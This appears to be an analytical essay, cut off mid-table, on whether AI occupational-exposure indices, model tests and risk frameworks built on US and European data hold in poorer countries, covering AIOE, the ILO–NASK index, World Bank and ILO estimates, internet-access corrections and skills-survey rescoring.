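# Do AI capability and risk assessments built on rich economies hold in poorer ones?

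## What is being assessed, and what it means for an assessment to transfer

Governments, companies and researchers assess artificial intelligence (AI) to judge what it can do, whose work it will change and what harm it may cause. Most of the data they use come from the United States and Europe, and most of the text is in English. Most people live elsewhere, and low- and middle-income countries had 6.79 billion inhabitants in 2025, according to FRED's *Population, Total for Low and Middle Income Countries* (2026), a World Bank series republished by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. Whether a finding about AI in Ohio also holds in Mali is an empirical question, and the answer may depend on the kind of assessment that produced the finding.

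### Exposure indices, model tests and risk frameworks

An exposure index scores occupations by how far AI could do or speed up their tasks. Its builders start from a list of what people in each occupation do, ask experts, crowd workers or a language model (a text-generating system such as ChatGPT) how well AI could handle each item, and combine the answers. The lists usually come from O\*NET, the US government's database of the tasks and abilities that each occupation requires. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025), a review written partly by staff of the International Labour Organization (ILO), notes that only a few countries, such as the United States, Italy and Germany, regularly collect task data. The widely used AI Occupational Exposure index (AIOE) of Felten, Raj and Seamans draws on O\*NET and links AI applications to human abilities such as oral comprehension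 and arm-hand steadiness.

O\*NET has few alternatives. Hurulle and Ekanayake (2026) compared the main ones in *Interpreting AI Exposure Estimates*, a note for the Sri Lankan think tank LIRNEasia. O\*NET covers about 900 occupations and 19,000 tasks. ISCO-08, the international classification that most national statistical offices follow, has 436 occupations and 3,123 tasks, and puts orthopaedic surgeons in one class with all other specialist doctors. A Polish classification is larger than either, with about 2,500 occupations and 29,753 tasks. The ILO drew on it for its 2025 index of exposure to generative AI (the ILO–NASK index), arguing that Poland shares features with both richer and poorer economies.

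Exposure scores do not forecast job loss. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues list five limits common to all such measures: they take the existing work process as fixed, leave out wages and costs, do not estimate the likelihood of adoption, rest on opinion about what AI can do, and have no agreed interpretation. All five apply in rich economies as much as in poor ones. Some apparent failures to transfer may therefore arise because the index never predicted much even in the economy it was built on.

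Tests of a model's ability or safety give it a fixed set of questions or requests and score the replies. In an ability test, the score is typically the share of correct answers; in a safety test, it is often the refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that the model declines. English dominates both the questions and the material from which models learn. *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries* (Misra, Zamir and colleagues, 2025) reports that nearly half of web content is in English, although only 5.1% of people speak it as a first language and many more read it as a second. Developers may advertise support for a long list of languages, but they evaluate most models mainly in languages with plenty of data, according to *BYOL* (Zamir, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft project to extend models to neglected languages. The BYOL team had to commission human translations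 of a general-knowledge test to get a version in Chichewa, a main language of Malawi.

A risk framework is a law, standard or company policy that sets out how people should identify, test, reduce and report AI risks. It depends more on institutions than on a dataset. Its drafters tend to assume that a country has a regulator with technical staff, courts that hear complaints, firms that keep records and outside experts who can check them. Rich states mostly have these. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* counts strong institutions among the "complements" that AI needs and that developing countries often lack. It advises their governments to begin with voluntary industry standards and to use existing laws where markets do not protect people, but those laws help only where somebody enforces them.

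### Income groups, informal work and low-resource languages

Each July the World Bank sorts economies into four groups by gross national income per person. The current thresholds in the table come from Our World in Data's *World Bank income groups* (2026). The low-income population comes from the World Bank's *Low income* country page, and the lower-middle population from FRED's *Population, Total for Lower Middle Income Countries* (2026). The upper-middle figure is the total in FRED's *Population, Total for Middle Income Countries* (2026) minus the lower-middle population. The informality rates are from the ILO's 2026 employment trends, as reported by Macao News.

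| Income group | National income per person, 2025 | Population, 2025 | Workers in informal jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | up to $1,175 | 0.77 billion | 90.2% |
| Lower-middle | $1,176 to $4,635 | 2.95 billion | 83.4% |
| Upper-middle | $4,636 to $14,375 | 3.08 billion | 53% |

Countries with income per head above $14,375 are high-income. The boundaries are administrative, and a country can cross one even if little there has changed. The World Bank's *Who moves up and why?* (2026) explains that Togo left the low-income group in July 2026 mainly because a census cut its population estimate by 11.7%, which raised its income per head. Viet Nam, the Philippines and Sri Lanka moved from lower-middle to upper-middle income in the same update. A 2024 paper's result for "lower-middle-income countries" therefore describes a different set of countries from the one the phrase now covers.

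Informal work is work outside registration, labour law and social insurance. Our World in Data's *Share of workers in informal employment* (2026) defines it by the lack of basic social or legal protection and employment benefits, and excludes illicit activity. The term applies to jobs rather than workers, so a bookkeeper at a registered company can hold an informal job if the employer pays no social insurance. The UN Statistics Division's *Decent work and employment* reports that 57.8% of workers worldwide were in informal employment in 2024, and nearly nine in ten in sub-Saharan Africa. UN News (2026) cites an ILO estimate of around 2.1 billion informal workers in 2026. Statisticians have revised the definition, so the old and new series are not fully comparable. Hurulle and Ekanayake point out that online job advertisements, a popular source on changing skills, over-represent formal and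 white-collar work.

A low-resource language has little digital text to train or test models on, however many people speak it. Researchers define the term differently. *NaijaNLP* (2025), a survey of work on Nigerian languages, classes over 90% of the world's 7,170 languages as low-resource but acknowledges that there is no consensus definition. *In Data or Invisible* (2026) found criteria ranging from loose labels such as "less studied" to social and political conditions and people's access to devices. Zamir and colleagues classify languages by the number of words in a cleaned collection of web text. Languages with up to 5 million words are "extreme-low-resource", those with up to 2 billion are "low", those with up to 100 billion are "mid", and those above that are "high". They estimate that fewer than 100 languages have enough text to matter in training.

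All these figures count languages. Counting the people affected is harder, because a language's digital presence doesn't always match its number of speakers and because many people use several languages. Icelandic is well supplied with digital resources, while Saraiki, which has millions of speakers in Pakistan, is not. Misra and colleagues, who sorted whole countries by their dominant language, acknowledge that data on second-language speakers are often missing. They classify Benin as high-resource and neighbouring Burkina Faso as low-resource, though French has long been the language of administration in both. Official status is also a poor guide to what people speak. English is official in Malawi, but fewer than 4% of Malawians speak it.

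Language and poverty also overlap, so it is hard to tell which of them keeps people from using AI. In the countries that Misra and colleagues labelled low-resource, 9.9% of working-age people used AI in 2025, against 21.3% elsewhere. After they adjusted for income, electricity, internet access and age, a gap of 2.1 percentage points remained, about a fifth of the low-resource countries' rate. Two of their four estimation methods gave ranges that just include zero. Language probably matters, but most of the raw difference is associated with income, infrastructure and age.

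### Transfer and four ways it fails

An assessment transfers if its conclusions hold somewhere other than where its data came from. A single index can transfer in part, because some of its conclusions may hold while others don't. It may correctly rank clerks above farmers in both Ohio and Mali, yet greatly overestimate or underestimate how many Malian workers AI will affect.

ISCO-08, the international classification of occupations, has the same heading for an accounts clerk at a plumbing-supply company in Ohio and an accounts clerk at a grain wholesaler in a market town in Mali. Mali is a low-income country where much trade is conducted in Bambara and official paperwork is in French.

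**The mix of jobs or users differs.** Even if the two clerks do identical work and the index scores it correctly, a conclusion about the whole economy can fail because office clerks are common in Ohio and scarce in Mali. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues cite ILO estimates that 5.5% of jobs in high-income countries and 0.4% in low-income countries are in the category with the highest potential for automation. Analysts with a local labour force survey can correct for this fairly easily by keeping the scores and reweighting them to match local employment. Model tests have the same problem. An average over English prompts describes the Ohio clerk's experience well enough but gives no weight to a question in Bambara.

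**The same job, word or request means something different.** The Ohio clerk matches invoices in accounting software. Her Malian counterpart may write credit sales in a notebook, remember which farmers pay after the harvest, visit those who have not paid, and translate the result into French for the tax office. An index based on the Ohio tasks would overstate how much of this work AI could take over, and could miss how useful a good translation tool would be. New weights would not fix this, because the score itself is wrong. How often this happens should vary by occupation. Hurulle and Ekanayake think it more defensible to assume similar tasks for software engineers than for farmers, whose work depends on soil, climate and equipment, and they doubt that a paediatrician's work is the same where patient loads and resources differ. But del Rio-Chanona and colleagues suggest that even an IT developer's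 role might differ substantially between the United States and India.

Words also change meaning between economies. "Overdue" might mean thirty days in Ohio and "after the harvest" in the market town, so the locally sensible answer to a faithfully translated test question would be marked wrong. A rule that employers must tell employees when software evaluates them does little for a clerk who has no contract.

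**The conditions that an effect needs are missing.** Here the tasks may match and the tool may work, but the clerk cannot use it. According to the World Bank, 48.8% of people in low-income countries had electricity in 2024 and 23% were online in 2025. Mahler, Wang and Weber (2026), in *Inequalities in Use of and Exposure to Artificial Intelligence*, add that a five-gigabyte mobile data package in these countries costs more than 15% of an average person's total budget. They treat poor access and different tasks as separate reasons why AIOE probably understates the gap in exposure between rich and poor countries. National averages may understate access for a clerk in a town, who is more likely than a farmer to have a phone and a signal. But her ledger is on paper, and software that reconciles accounts needs digital records.

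Missing conditions can also change faster than the content of a job. The World Bank reports that middle-income countries supplied half of ChatGPT's traffic within six months of its launch, and it describes AI advice delivered by voice call to basic phones. A forecast that fails in Mali in 2026 because power or connectivity is lacking could come true there later. For a risk framework, the missing condition is more often staff, and cheaper phones do not fix a staff shortage.

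**The outcome measured is not the one that matters locally.** If the Ohio clerk loses her job to software, she can claim benefits and will probably show up in the unemployment figures. The Malian clerk has no benefits to claim, so she may be selling phone credit the following week, and statisticians will still count her as employed. In low-income countries, unemployment was 4.9% in 2025, the same rate the ILO projects for the whole world in 2026, yet nearly 68% of workers live in extreme or moderate poverty. A study that measured only unemployment could correctly find that AI had no effect on it in Mali, even if the clerk's earnings had halved. Tests of AI ability have the same weakness when they score answers to accounting questions but the wholesaler needs to get paid.

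### Agreement between indices

Builders of exposure indices often check a new index against an older one. In *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026), three language models each rated 17,951 occupation-task pairs from O\*NET, and the results correlated at 0.91 to 0.92 with an earlier exposure score (1 would be perfect agreement). *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025) reports a high correlation with the scores of Eloundou and colleagues, a standard benchmark for O\*NET tasks. Because the two used very different prompts, the paper concludes that this "validates the standard AI annotation methodology".

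Such agreement is reasonable evidence on whether the wording of a prompt matters, but it has no bearing on transfer. Let *E* be the true exposure of accounts clerks in Ohio, and let two indices estimate it as *E + a* and *E + b*, with errors *a* and *b*. If the work differs in Mali, true exposure there is *E + d*. Both indices still give the Malian clerk their Ohio scores, because neither contains any information about her. How closely they agree depends on *a* and *b*, not on *d*, so they could match perfectly and be wrong about Mali by the same amount. The review by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues has the same limit, because it converted seven measures to US occupation codes to compare them.

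Disagreement between measures doesn't prove that an assessment fails to transfer. *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025) found that its scores correlate at 0.75 to 0.80 with other measures designed for generative AI, but at −0.58 with Frey and Osborne's 2017 estimates of which jobs computers could automate. The difference comes from the technology being assessed, not the country. Raters also sometimes disagree about American tasks. The scores in *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) correlate at only about 0.54 with the task scores of Eloundou and colleagues, and the paper cites evidence that results can shift substantially when a different language model applies the same scoring scheme.

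A comparison with behaviour is more informative. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) compared several indices with recorded use of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, across 756 occupational groups in the US classification. The Eloundou benchmark correlated with use at 0.64, and the best new index at 0.69. An index can fail this check, so passing it has some value. But to say anything about the clerk in Mali, researchers would need records of what clerks there do, or of what happened to their work once AI arrived.

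## Applying one exposure score to every country's jobs

Researchers usually estimate AI exposure in poor countries by taking one score for each occupation, looking up how many people in the country work in it, and adding up the results. Since the scores are the same everywhere, a country's estimate depends only on its mix of jobs.

### How three indices score an occupation

Felten, Raj and Seamans built AIOE from ten applications of AI, such as image recognition and language modelling, whose progress the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, had been tracking. They matched these applications to the 52 abilities in O\*NET. An ability scores highly if many applications overlap with it, and an occupation scores highly if it relies on such abilities. The scores rank occupations against each other, with no threshold above which AI could do the job.

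Eloundou and colleagues used a more concrete test in *GPTs are GPTs* (2023). They had people and the language model GPT-4 rate the tasks in O\*NET. In the World Bank's summary, a task is exposed if a language model could do it as well as a person in less than half the time. Drafting payment reminders counts if a chatbot cuts a clerk's time from an hour to 25 minutes, but visiting a farmer who has not paid does not count. The results depend heavily on what software raters imagine around the model. When they allow for supporting tools and other generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code), up to 49% of US workers could have at least half their tasks exposed. Eloundou and colleagues treat exposure as a proxy for economic impact and do not separate automation, where AI does a task in a worker's place, from augmentation, where AI helps the worker do it.

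The ILO–NASK index is an attempt to separate them. *Disruption without Dividend* (Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler, 2026) describes how the ILO and NASK, Poland's national research institute, built it. The team started with the Polish task list, surveyed 1,640 workers, had experts check the results and used an AI model to help produce the scores. Each score reflects how feasible people think it is for generative AI to automate the task. The team then calculated the mean and standard deviation of the task scores for every ISCO-08 occupation. The standard deviation measures how widely the scores spread.

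Two invented occupations with three tasks each show why the spread matters. The tasks in the first all score 0.5, while those in the second score 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. Both occupations have a mean of 0.5, but the standard deviation is zero in the first and about 0.33 in the second. A worker in the second occupation might hand the first task to AI and spend more time on the last, which AI can hardly do. The index therefore uses both the mean and the spread to sort exposed occupations into four gradients. Gradient 1 combines a low mean with a wide spread, and gradient 4 combines the highest mean with a narrow one. The remaining occupations fall under "minimal exposure" or "not exposed".

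Gmyrek and colleagues associate gradients 1 and 2 with augmentation and gradients 3 and 4 with automation. They cite US research by Hampole and colleagues in which demand for labour fell as the average exposure of workers' tasks rose, but increased when exposure varied more across those tasks. This supports the rule in a rich economy, but the rule is still an inference, because the scores rate how far AI could take over a task and nobody rated how much AI would help with it.

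### The same scores with different job mixes

The calculation for a country is a weighted average:

*E*(*c*) = Σ *s*(*o*, *c*) × *x*(*o*)

Here *s*(*o*, *c*) is the share of country *c*'s workers in occupation *o*, and *x*(*o*) is the occupation's score. The sum runs over all occupations. The score doesn't depend on *c*, so the formula assumes that an occupation is equally exposed in every country. An example with two invented countries and three occupations shows what follows from this assumption.

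| Occupation | Score | Share of jobs in country A | Share of jobs in country B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office clerks | 0.7 | 20% | 5% |
| Shop workers | 0.4 | 60% | 30% |
| Farmers | 0.1 | 20% | 65% |

Country A's average is 0.14 + 0.24 + 0.02 = 0.40. Country B's is 0.035 + 0.12 + 0.065 = 0.22. Many studies instead report the share of workers whose occupation scores above a cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.3, 80% of workers in A and 35% in B count as exposed, a ratio of a little over two to one. With a cut-off of 0.5, the shares drop to 20% and 5%, and the ratio becomes four to one, even though the jobs and the technology are the same.

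If country B's clerks should score 0.4 because they work on paper, the average falls only from 0.22 to 0.205, but the share above 0.5 falls from 5% to zero. If instead its shop workers should score 0.2, the share above 0.3 falls from 35% to 5%. A modest error in a common occupation can therefore matter more than a large one in a rare occupation, especially when the score is close to the cut-off. In poor countries the common occupations are farming, petty trade and driving, and American and Polish task lists are least informative about these.

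### Results for 25 and 135 countries

In *The Exposure of Workers to Artificial Intelligence in Low- and Middle-Income Countries*, World Bank economists Demombynes, Langbein and Weber (2025) applied AIOE to labour force surveys from 25 countries, covering about 3 million workers and representing a population of 3.5 billion. They converted the US occupation codes to ISCO-08 and rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 100. The original scores ran from −2.67 for dancers to 1.58 for genetic counsellors. On the new scale, payroll clerks score 95, customs inspectors 58 and roofers 10.

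Average exposure was 37 in low-income countries, 44 in lower-middle-income, 49 in upper-middle-income and 63 in high-income ones. The scale runs from 0 for the lowest-ranked occupation, dancers and choreographers, to 100 for the highest, financial managers. The US average of 62 therefore does not mean that 62% of workers are exposed, although the paper's conclusion describes it that way.

Demombynes and colleagues divided the exposure scores into four bands. The top band contains 12% of workers in low-income countries and 15% in lower-middle-income ones. In low-income countries, 62% of rural workers are in the lowest band, compared with 19% of urban workers. Average scores can also differ widely within an income group. The study classes both Mongolia and Tanzania as lower-middle-income, but Mongolia averages 54 and Tanzania 39, a larger difference than the one between the low-income and upper-middle-income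 averages. The sample includes only four low-income countries and two high-income ones, the United States and Chile.

The economists warn that the same occupation probably involves more sophisticated tasks in the United States than in a developing country, so their results for poorer countries are likely to be an upper bound. They tried to limit the problem by using detailed four-digit occupation codes, and they tested the approach on agriculture. Farm-sector workers have an average exposure score of 41 in the United States and 27 in low-income countries, because 47% of the American workers are production managers, while nearly half of those in low-income countries are subsistence farmers or crop labourers.

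This test shows that detailed codes capture differences in who does what within a sector, but not that a production manager does the same work in both places, because every production manager gets the same score. The same limit affects another of the paper's findings. After adjusting for broad occupation, sector and other characteristics, Demombynes and colleagues found higher exposure among self-employed and unpaid workers than among paid employees in low- and middle-income countries, and took this as a sign of a large difference in task structure. But the data show only that self-employed people tend to be in higher-scoring codes. A trader with a roadside stall and a supermarket manager may share a code, and therefore a score. Most self-employment in poor countries is informal, so the index is weakest for a very large group of workers.

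Gmyrek and colleagues at the ILO and the World Bank applied the ILO–NASK index to 135 countries with 67% of the world's employment. About 15% of jobs in low-income economies and 32% in high-income ones fall into one of the index's four exposure gradients. Most of the difference is in gradients 3 and 4, which contain about 17% of working women and 11% of working men in high-income countries, but less than 3% of each in low-income ones.

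To cover many countries, the researchers had to guess at some of their job mixes. Only 26 of the 49 countries in the paper's list of surveys have four-digit occupation codes, and for most of the remaining countries the researchers had only broader published categories. They filled the gaps with averages from similar "donor" countries, chosen by job mix, internet use, region, income and population. If a low-income country reports only its total number of clerks, the split between bank tellers and filing clerks is based on the donor countries' averages.

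Among college graduates, 32.5% are exposed in low-income countries and 37.7% in high-income ones, a much smaller gap than for all workers. This doesn't by itself show that exposure works similarly everywhere. The fixed scores produce part of the similarity, because graduates tend to hold jobs with the same titles across the world and the calculation gives jobs with the same title the same score. Later in the same paper, Gmyrek and colleagues use skills surveys to adjust for what workers do and conclude that the fixed scores overstate exposure in developing countries.

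### Jobs that AI could change but workers who are offline

An exposed job matters less if the worker cannot reach the technology. Demombynes and colleagues compared occupations with household electricity and found that around 41% of workers in low-income countries had none, against 5% in lower-middle-income countries. Gmyrek and colleagues made a similar correction for the internet, splitting each exposure figure according to whether workers were online:

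exposed and online = exposed × probability of being online

In Mali, 12% of jobs are exposed, but only 10% of the people in them have internet access. Adjusting for access leaves 1.2% of workers in jobs that are exposed and connected. The adjustment changes nothing in Switzerland and Singapore, where about a third of workers have exposed jobs and all of them are online. Even for the same occupation, the effect can vary greatly between countries. Shop sales assistants make up 6.7% of employment in Poland and 5.1% in Guinea-Bissau, but nearly all the Polish assistants are online, compared with 4.3% of those in Guinea-Bissau.

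Mali's few connected workers are probably also its richest. In the wealthiest fifth of households, 26% of workers have jobs open to augmentation, but according to the paper "only 22 percent" have the internet access they need. The 22% is probably a share of the 26%, because 22% of all workers in that fifth would be more than 4% of the workforce, which is impossible given the national total. On that reading, connected workers with such jobs in the wealthiest fifth make up about 1.1% of all workers, almost the entire national figure.

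Gmyrek and colleagues counted 441.8 million jobs in gradients 1 and 2 across 49 countries. People without internet access hold 66.9 million of these jobs, or 15.1%. Managers, technicians, and service and sales workers make up much of this group, along with many drivers in poorer countries. The 49 countries have 43% of global employment and do not include China. The researchers expect the true gap to be larger because many low-income countries lack good data.

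The correction is sensible, but its precision is limited. Surveys in 18 countries had no question on internet access, so the researchers predicted it from workers' characteristics and national statistics. Their model classified 83% of people correctly where they could check. Among the other countries, West African and Latin American surveys record internet access for the household, while the OECD's adult skills survey, which covers mostly rich countries, records what individuals do with their own devices outside work. The researchers chose the OECD question that best matched the household survey in Chile, with 97.2% against 97.4%. Almost any two questions about internet access will agree in a country where nearly everyone is online, so this match does not show that they would agree in Mali, where someone might use a phone in town but live in a household without a connection. Mali's survey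 is also from 2021, before the release of ChatGPT.

Measuring access at work may give yet another result. In an earlier study of Latin America and the Caribbean, Gmyrek and colleagues found that nearly half of the jobs that could benefit from augmentation could not, because workers lacked basic digital technology at work. The newer figure of 15.1% covers different countries, so the two are not directly comparable. Still, a shop assistant with a smartphone at home but no computer at work would count as connected under a measure of home access but not under one of workplace access.

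### Disruption without dividend

Gmyrek and colleagues conclude from these numbers that developing countries may feel the disruption from AI before the productivity gains. Poor countries have few jobs at high risk of automation, which should protect them, but most people in those jobs are already online. In low-income countries, 13.2% of college graduates work in automation-prone occupations, and 72% of those graduates have internet access. People whose jobs AI could augment are much less likely to be online.

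Even a few job losses would be worrying. Office jobs are a small part of employment in low-income countries, but they are often among the best paid, and they have historically given women and young people a way into secure work. Governments in these countries also have less money to support people who lose them. Gmyrek and colleagues call the long-run danger a "white-collar bypass", in which AI does the work that would otherwise have created office jobs as a country grew richer.

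The estimate depends on the assumption that a worker who is online can be displaced quickly. But a clerk's employer, or sometimes a customer, decides whether to replace her, and her own internet connection has little to do with that decision. To replace a clerk, the grain wholesaler in the Malian market town would need digital accounts, software that can handle Bambara conversations and French tax forms, and someone to fix mistakes. The surveys behind the estimate do not cover the employer's equipment.

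Whether it pays to replace part of a job with software also depends on wages, because the software must cost less than the wages for the work it takes over. Suppose a system costs $200 a month and does half of a clerk's work. An employer who pays the clerk $3,500 a month would save money, since half of that is $1,750, but one who pays $150 would save only $75 in wages and lose money overall. Exposure scores leave out wages and costs, so they can't show when AI would become cheap enough to change this result.

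Workers who are offline can still lose work, however. A typist in a town with poor connections can lose business if customers start producing documents on their own phones. A foreign client with a good connection can stop buying services from an office in another country, even if that office is offline. Gmyrek and colleagues cite evidence of falls in outsourcing to developing countries after ChatGPT's release. Offline workers can also get some benefits from AI, because some of the tools that the World Bank describes run on a phone without a connection.

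Early evidence on hiring gives the premise little general support. In a World Bank analysis of online job postings from 84 economies between 2021 and 2025, ChatGPT's release reduced demand for easily substituted roles much more in high-income countries than elsewhere. The effect in low- and middle-income countries was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero. This suggests that a connected workforce is not enough to make displacement fast, but it does not refute the argument, because online postings miss most informal work and many small employers, and displacement could still grow.

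Gmyrek and colleagues have established the narrower point that workers in the most exposed jobs in poor countries tend to be better connected than workers in moderately exposed jobs. Connected workers can benefit from using AI as well as lose work to it, and the data do not show which will come first. The white-collar bypass, by contrast, concerns people whom firms never hire. It could happen even if no current clerk lost a job, and data on today's occupations cannot confirm it or rule it out.

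### The World Bank's more hopeful reading

The World Bank used the same ILO–NASK gradients in its *World Development Report 2026* and reached a much more optimistic conclusion. In its August announcement of the report, the World Bank (2026) estimated that 4.5% of jobs in low- and middle-income countries are at risk of automation, compared with 14.2% in high-income countries. It expected AI to boost productivity meaningfully in 16.2% of jobs in low- and middle-income countries and 18.7% in high-income ones. By these figures, poorer countries have more than three jobs that AI could help for every one at risk, while rich countries have about 1.3.

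The World Bank and *Disruption without Dividend* agree on most of the underlying numbers but differ on how hard it is to turn AI's potential into benefits. The World Bank notes that almost 90% of workers in low- and lower-middle-income countries are in businesses with fewer than ten people, which often lack specialised skills in areas such as marketing or stock management. A chatbot could supply some of that expertise cheaply, and could reach many of these firms through messaging apps they already use. The World Bank also says that these gains depend on power, connectivity and skills. *Disruption without Dividend* gives more weight to the fact that many workers lack them now.

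Neither reading follows from the scores alone. The 16.2% is the share of jobs in occupations where AI could do some tasks and not others. The index was not designed to measure whether workers in those jobs would produce or earn more. The figure is also not corrected for internet access, and in Mali that correction removed nine-tenths of exposed jobs. The World Bank notes that the estimate also errs in the other direction, because it leaves out new tasks that AI might make possible. The average also covers a very wide range of countries. In low-income countries alone, less than 3% of workers face a high risk of automation, according to Gmyrek and colleagues.

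The report's foreword gives a different comparison, putting the share of jobs susceptible to automation at "less than a tenth" in developing economies and "more than a third" in high-income ones, without defining either. The first phrase is consistent with 4.5%, and the foreword's "one out of every six" jobs enhanced is close to 16.2%. But 14.2% is far below a third. The high-income figure most likely refers to all exposed jobs, including those that AI would mostly help. Adding 14.2% and 18.7% gives 32.9%, and the ILO's 2025 model put total exposure in high-income countries at 34%.

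If so, the foreword compares automation in poor countries with automation and augmentation combined in rich ones, which makes the difference look considerably larger than it does in the report's main figures. A consistent comparison gives 4.5% in poor countries against 14.2% in rich ones for automation, or 20.7% against 32.9% for all exposure. Rich countries are more exposed either way, by a factor of about three for automation and 1.6 for all exposure.

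### How much depends on the cut-off

Published estimates for low-income countries vary widely, even when they use related scores. The table adds a 2024 International Monetary Fund study by Cazzaniga and colleagues, whose results Demombynes and colleagues report. It also adds the ILO's 2025 model, which Gmyrek and colleagues cite for comparison.

| Estimate | Scores used | Who counts as exposed | Low-income countries | High-income countries |
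|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Monetary Fund | AIOE | Workers in occupations above the median score | 26% | 60% (advanced economies) |
| Demombynes and colleagues | AIOE | Workers in the top of four bands | 12% | not comparable (two countries) |
| ILO, 2025 model | ILO–NASK | Gradients 1 to 4 | 11% | 34% |
| Gmyrek and colleagues | ILO–NASK | Gradients 1 to 4 | 15% | 32% |
| Gmyrek and colleagues | ILO–NASK | Gradients 3 and 4 | under 3% | about 11% of men and 17% of women |

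The cut-off explains much of this variation. The World Bank calculates that the four gradients together cover about a quarter of all occupations, whereas the International Monetary Fund counted the upper half. When the World Bank used the median ILO–NASK score as the cut-off, its results became comparable to the Fund's. Worldwide totals are just as sensitive to the cut-off. In *Generative AI and Jobs A Refined Global Index of Occupational Exposure*, a summary on a European Union website, Párraga Pérez (2025) reports that about 25% of workers have some exposure but only 3.3% are in the highest category.

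The two rows that count all four gradients use the same index and the same definition, yet one gives 11% for low-income countries and the other gives 15%, which is more than a third higher. Since the scores are identical, the difference has to come from the countries included, the employment data or the method of filling gaps.

A fixed exposure score also assumes that AI's abilities won't change. In a World Bank model, if 2.5% of the remaining unexposed occupations became exposed each year, a quarter of employment in low- and middle-income countries would be exposed by 2035. At 10% a year, which would require AI to spread into manual work, the share would exceed half. Farm and factory jobs are common in these countries, so whether exposure stays low depends heavily on AI remaining poor at physical tasks.

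### Why correlated indices can still be wrong

The World Bank presents the similarity of the main indices as reassuring. In its comparison, the ILO–NASK scores correlate at 0.83 with Eloundou and colleagues' human ratings and at 0.85 with their GPT-4 ratings. They correlate at 0.78 with the language-model version of Felten and colleagues' index, but only at 0.65 with the image-recognition version.

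Correlation measures whether scores rise and fall together, so their level doesn't affect it. If a second index halved every score in the two-country example, it would correlate perfectly with the first. But with the cut-off still at 0.3, the exposed share in country B would fall from 35% to 5%. Correlations across a list of occupations can also hide differences in the few that matter most. Two indices might give similar scores to hundreds of professional and technical jobs but different scores to subsistence farming. That one occupation would hardly change the correlation, but in a low-income country it could determine the national total.

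The ILO–NASK index takes its task list from Poland, so its agreement with the American indices suggests that a ranking of occupations made in one high-income country also holds in another. That is a reason to trust the broad order, with clerks near the top and farm labourers near the bottom, in countries that are somewhat less similar. It is much weaker evidence of the level of exposure in a country like Mali.

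## Skills surveys: the same job title, different tasks

A labour force survey may record that someone in Accra is a manager, but not whether she spends the day writing reports or serving customers and unloading stock. Exposure indices fill this gap with data on what American or Polish managers do. Two international skills surveys provide better evidence, because interviewers asked workers what their jobs involve.

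The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs the Programme for the International Assessment of Adult Competencies (PIAAC). Its interviewers test adults' literacy and numeracy and ask how often they read manuals, calculate prices or give presentations at work. The World Bank's STEP surveys ask similar questions in poorer countries, mostly in towns and cities. Researchers can use the answers to give the same occupation a different score in each country, replacing the fixed score *x*(*o*) in the weighted average with *x*(*o*, *c*).

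### Turning 18 questions into an exposure score

In *Workers' Exposure to AI Across Development Stages*, Lewandowski, Madoń and Park (2025) use these surveys to estimate an AIOE score for each worker. AIOE depends on O\*NET's 52 abilities, most of which PIAAC and STEP do not measure directly. The researchers therefore looked for survey answers that predict the abilities in the United States, where both kinds of data exist.

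They chose 18 PIAAC questions about tasks such as supervising staff, planning one's own work, filling in forms, working physically for long periods, reading professional journals, and using email, spreadsheets and programming languages. They then dropped 17 of the 52 abilities because these had both little connection with AI and a weak link to the questions. In the United States, AIOE scores calculated from the remaining 35 abilities closely match the original scores, with a correlation of 0.98.

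For each ability, they ran a regression on more than 4,000 American workers to estimate how much each answer raises or lowers the O\*NET rating of that ability in the worker's occupation. Each ability's estimate uses three to eight questions. The estimate for written comprehension, for example, depends on how often people give presentations, plan their own activities and use email. Someone who uses email every day scores 0.19 higher on written comprehension than someone who never does, and 0.10 lower on static strength, the ability to lift and push heavy objects.

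To calculate a worker's exposure, the team multiplied each of the 35 predicted abilities by its AI score from AIOE, added the products and divided the sum by the number of abilities relevant to the occupation. The AI score is 0.64 for written comprehension and 0.28 for static strength. Daily email use raises a worker's predicted written comprehension by 0.19 and lowers predicted static strength by 0.10, which together add about 0.09 to the sum (0.64 × 0.19 − 0.28 × 0.10). Two accountants can therefore get different scores if one works by email and the other on paper.

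Across US occupation groups, the results correlate at 0.91 with AIOE and at 0.92 with the scores of Eloundou and colleagues. This is good evidence that a handful of survey questions can substitute for O\*NET's abilities in the United States. But the team fitted the weights to American workers, so the check cannot show whether those weights hold in Kenya.

O\*NET rates whole occupations, so the weights reflect differences between American occupations. Jobs with a lot of email, for example, tend to need more written comprehension. The weights may not hold when Lewandowski and colleagues use them to compare people in the same occupation in different countries. A Kenyan accountant who writes long letters by hand may need just as much written comprehension as an American one, but would get a lower score for not using email.

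The team applied the weights to 53 countries, using PIAAC, STEP and a survey of Chinese cities. For another 55 countries with no suitable survey, they predicted the exposure of each occupation group from national figures such as income per person, urbanisation and internet use. They made no predictions for countries poorer than Kenya, the poorest in their survey data, and Mali is not among the countries they covered.

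The predictions are better for managers, who are scarce in poor countries, than for shop workers and labourers, who are common there. In the surveyed countries, the national figures explain 84% of the variation in exposure for managers, but only 39% for service and sales workers and 25% for elementary occupations such as cleaners, labourers and street vendors.

### From 0.5 to 0.8 standard deviations

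Average exposure in the sample's least developed countries is about 0.5 US standard deviations below the American average with AIOE's fixed scores, and 0.8 below with scores from the surveys. Lewandowski and colleagues conclude that earlier studies overestimated exposure in low- and middle-income countries. *Workers' Exposure to Artificial Intelligence Across Development Stages* (2026), a later version for the Asian Development Bank, reports the same gap. Both versions report the gap for "low-income countries", but none of the 53 surveyed countries is on the list of low-income economies that Gmyrek and colleagues use.

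The correction matters most for managers, professionals and technicians, whose exposure rises clearly with national income. Clerks are the most exposed group in both rich and poor countries, and exposure in elementary occupations has no consistent relationship with national income. A fixed index would therefore correctly place Ghana's clerks near the top but probably overstate its managers' exposure.

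A country's gap in exposure with the United States can come from its mix of jobs, from what people do in those jobs, or from the two together. The example below is invented and leaves out farmers, as the paper does. Exposure is measured in US standard deviations, with the US average set at zero.

| Occupation group | US share of jobs | US exposure | Poorer country's share of jobs | Poorer country's exposure |
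|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals | 40% | 0.9 | 20% | 0.3 |
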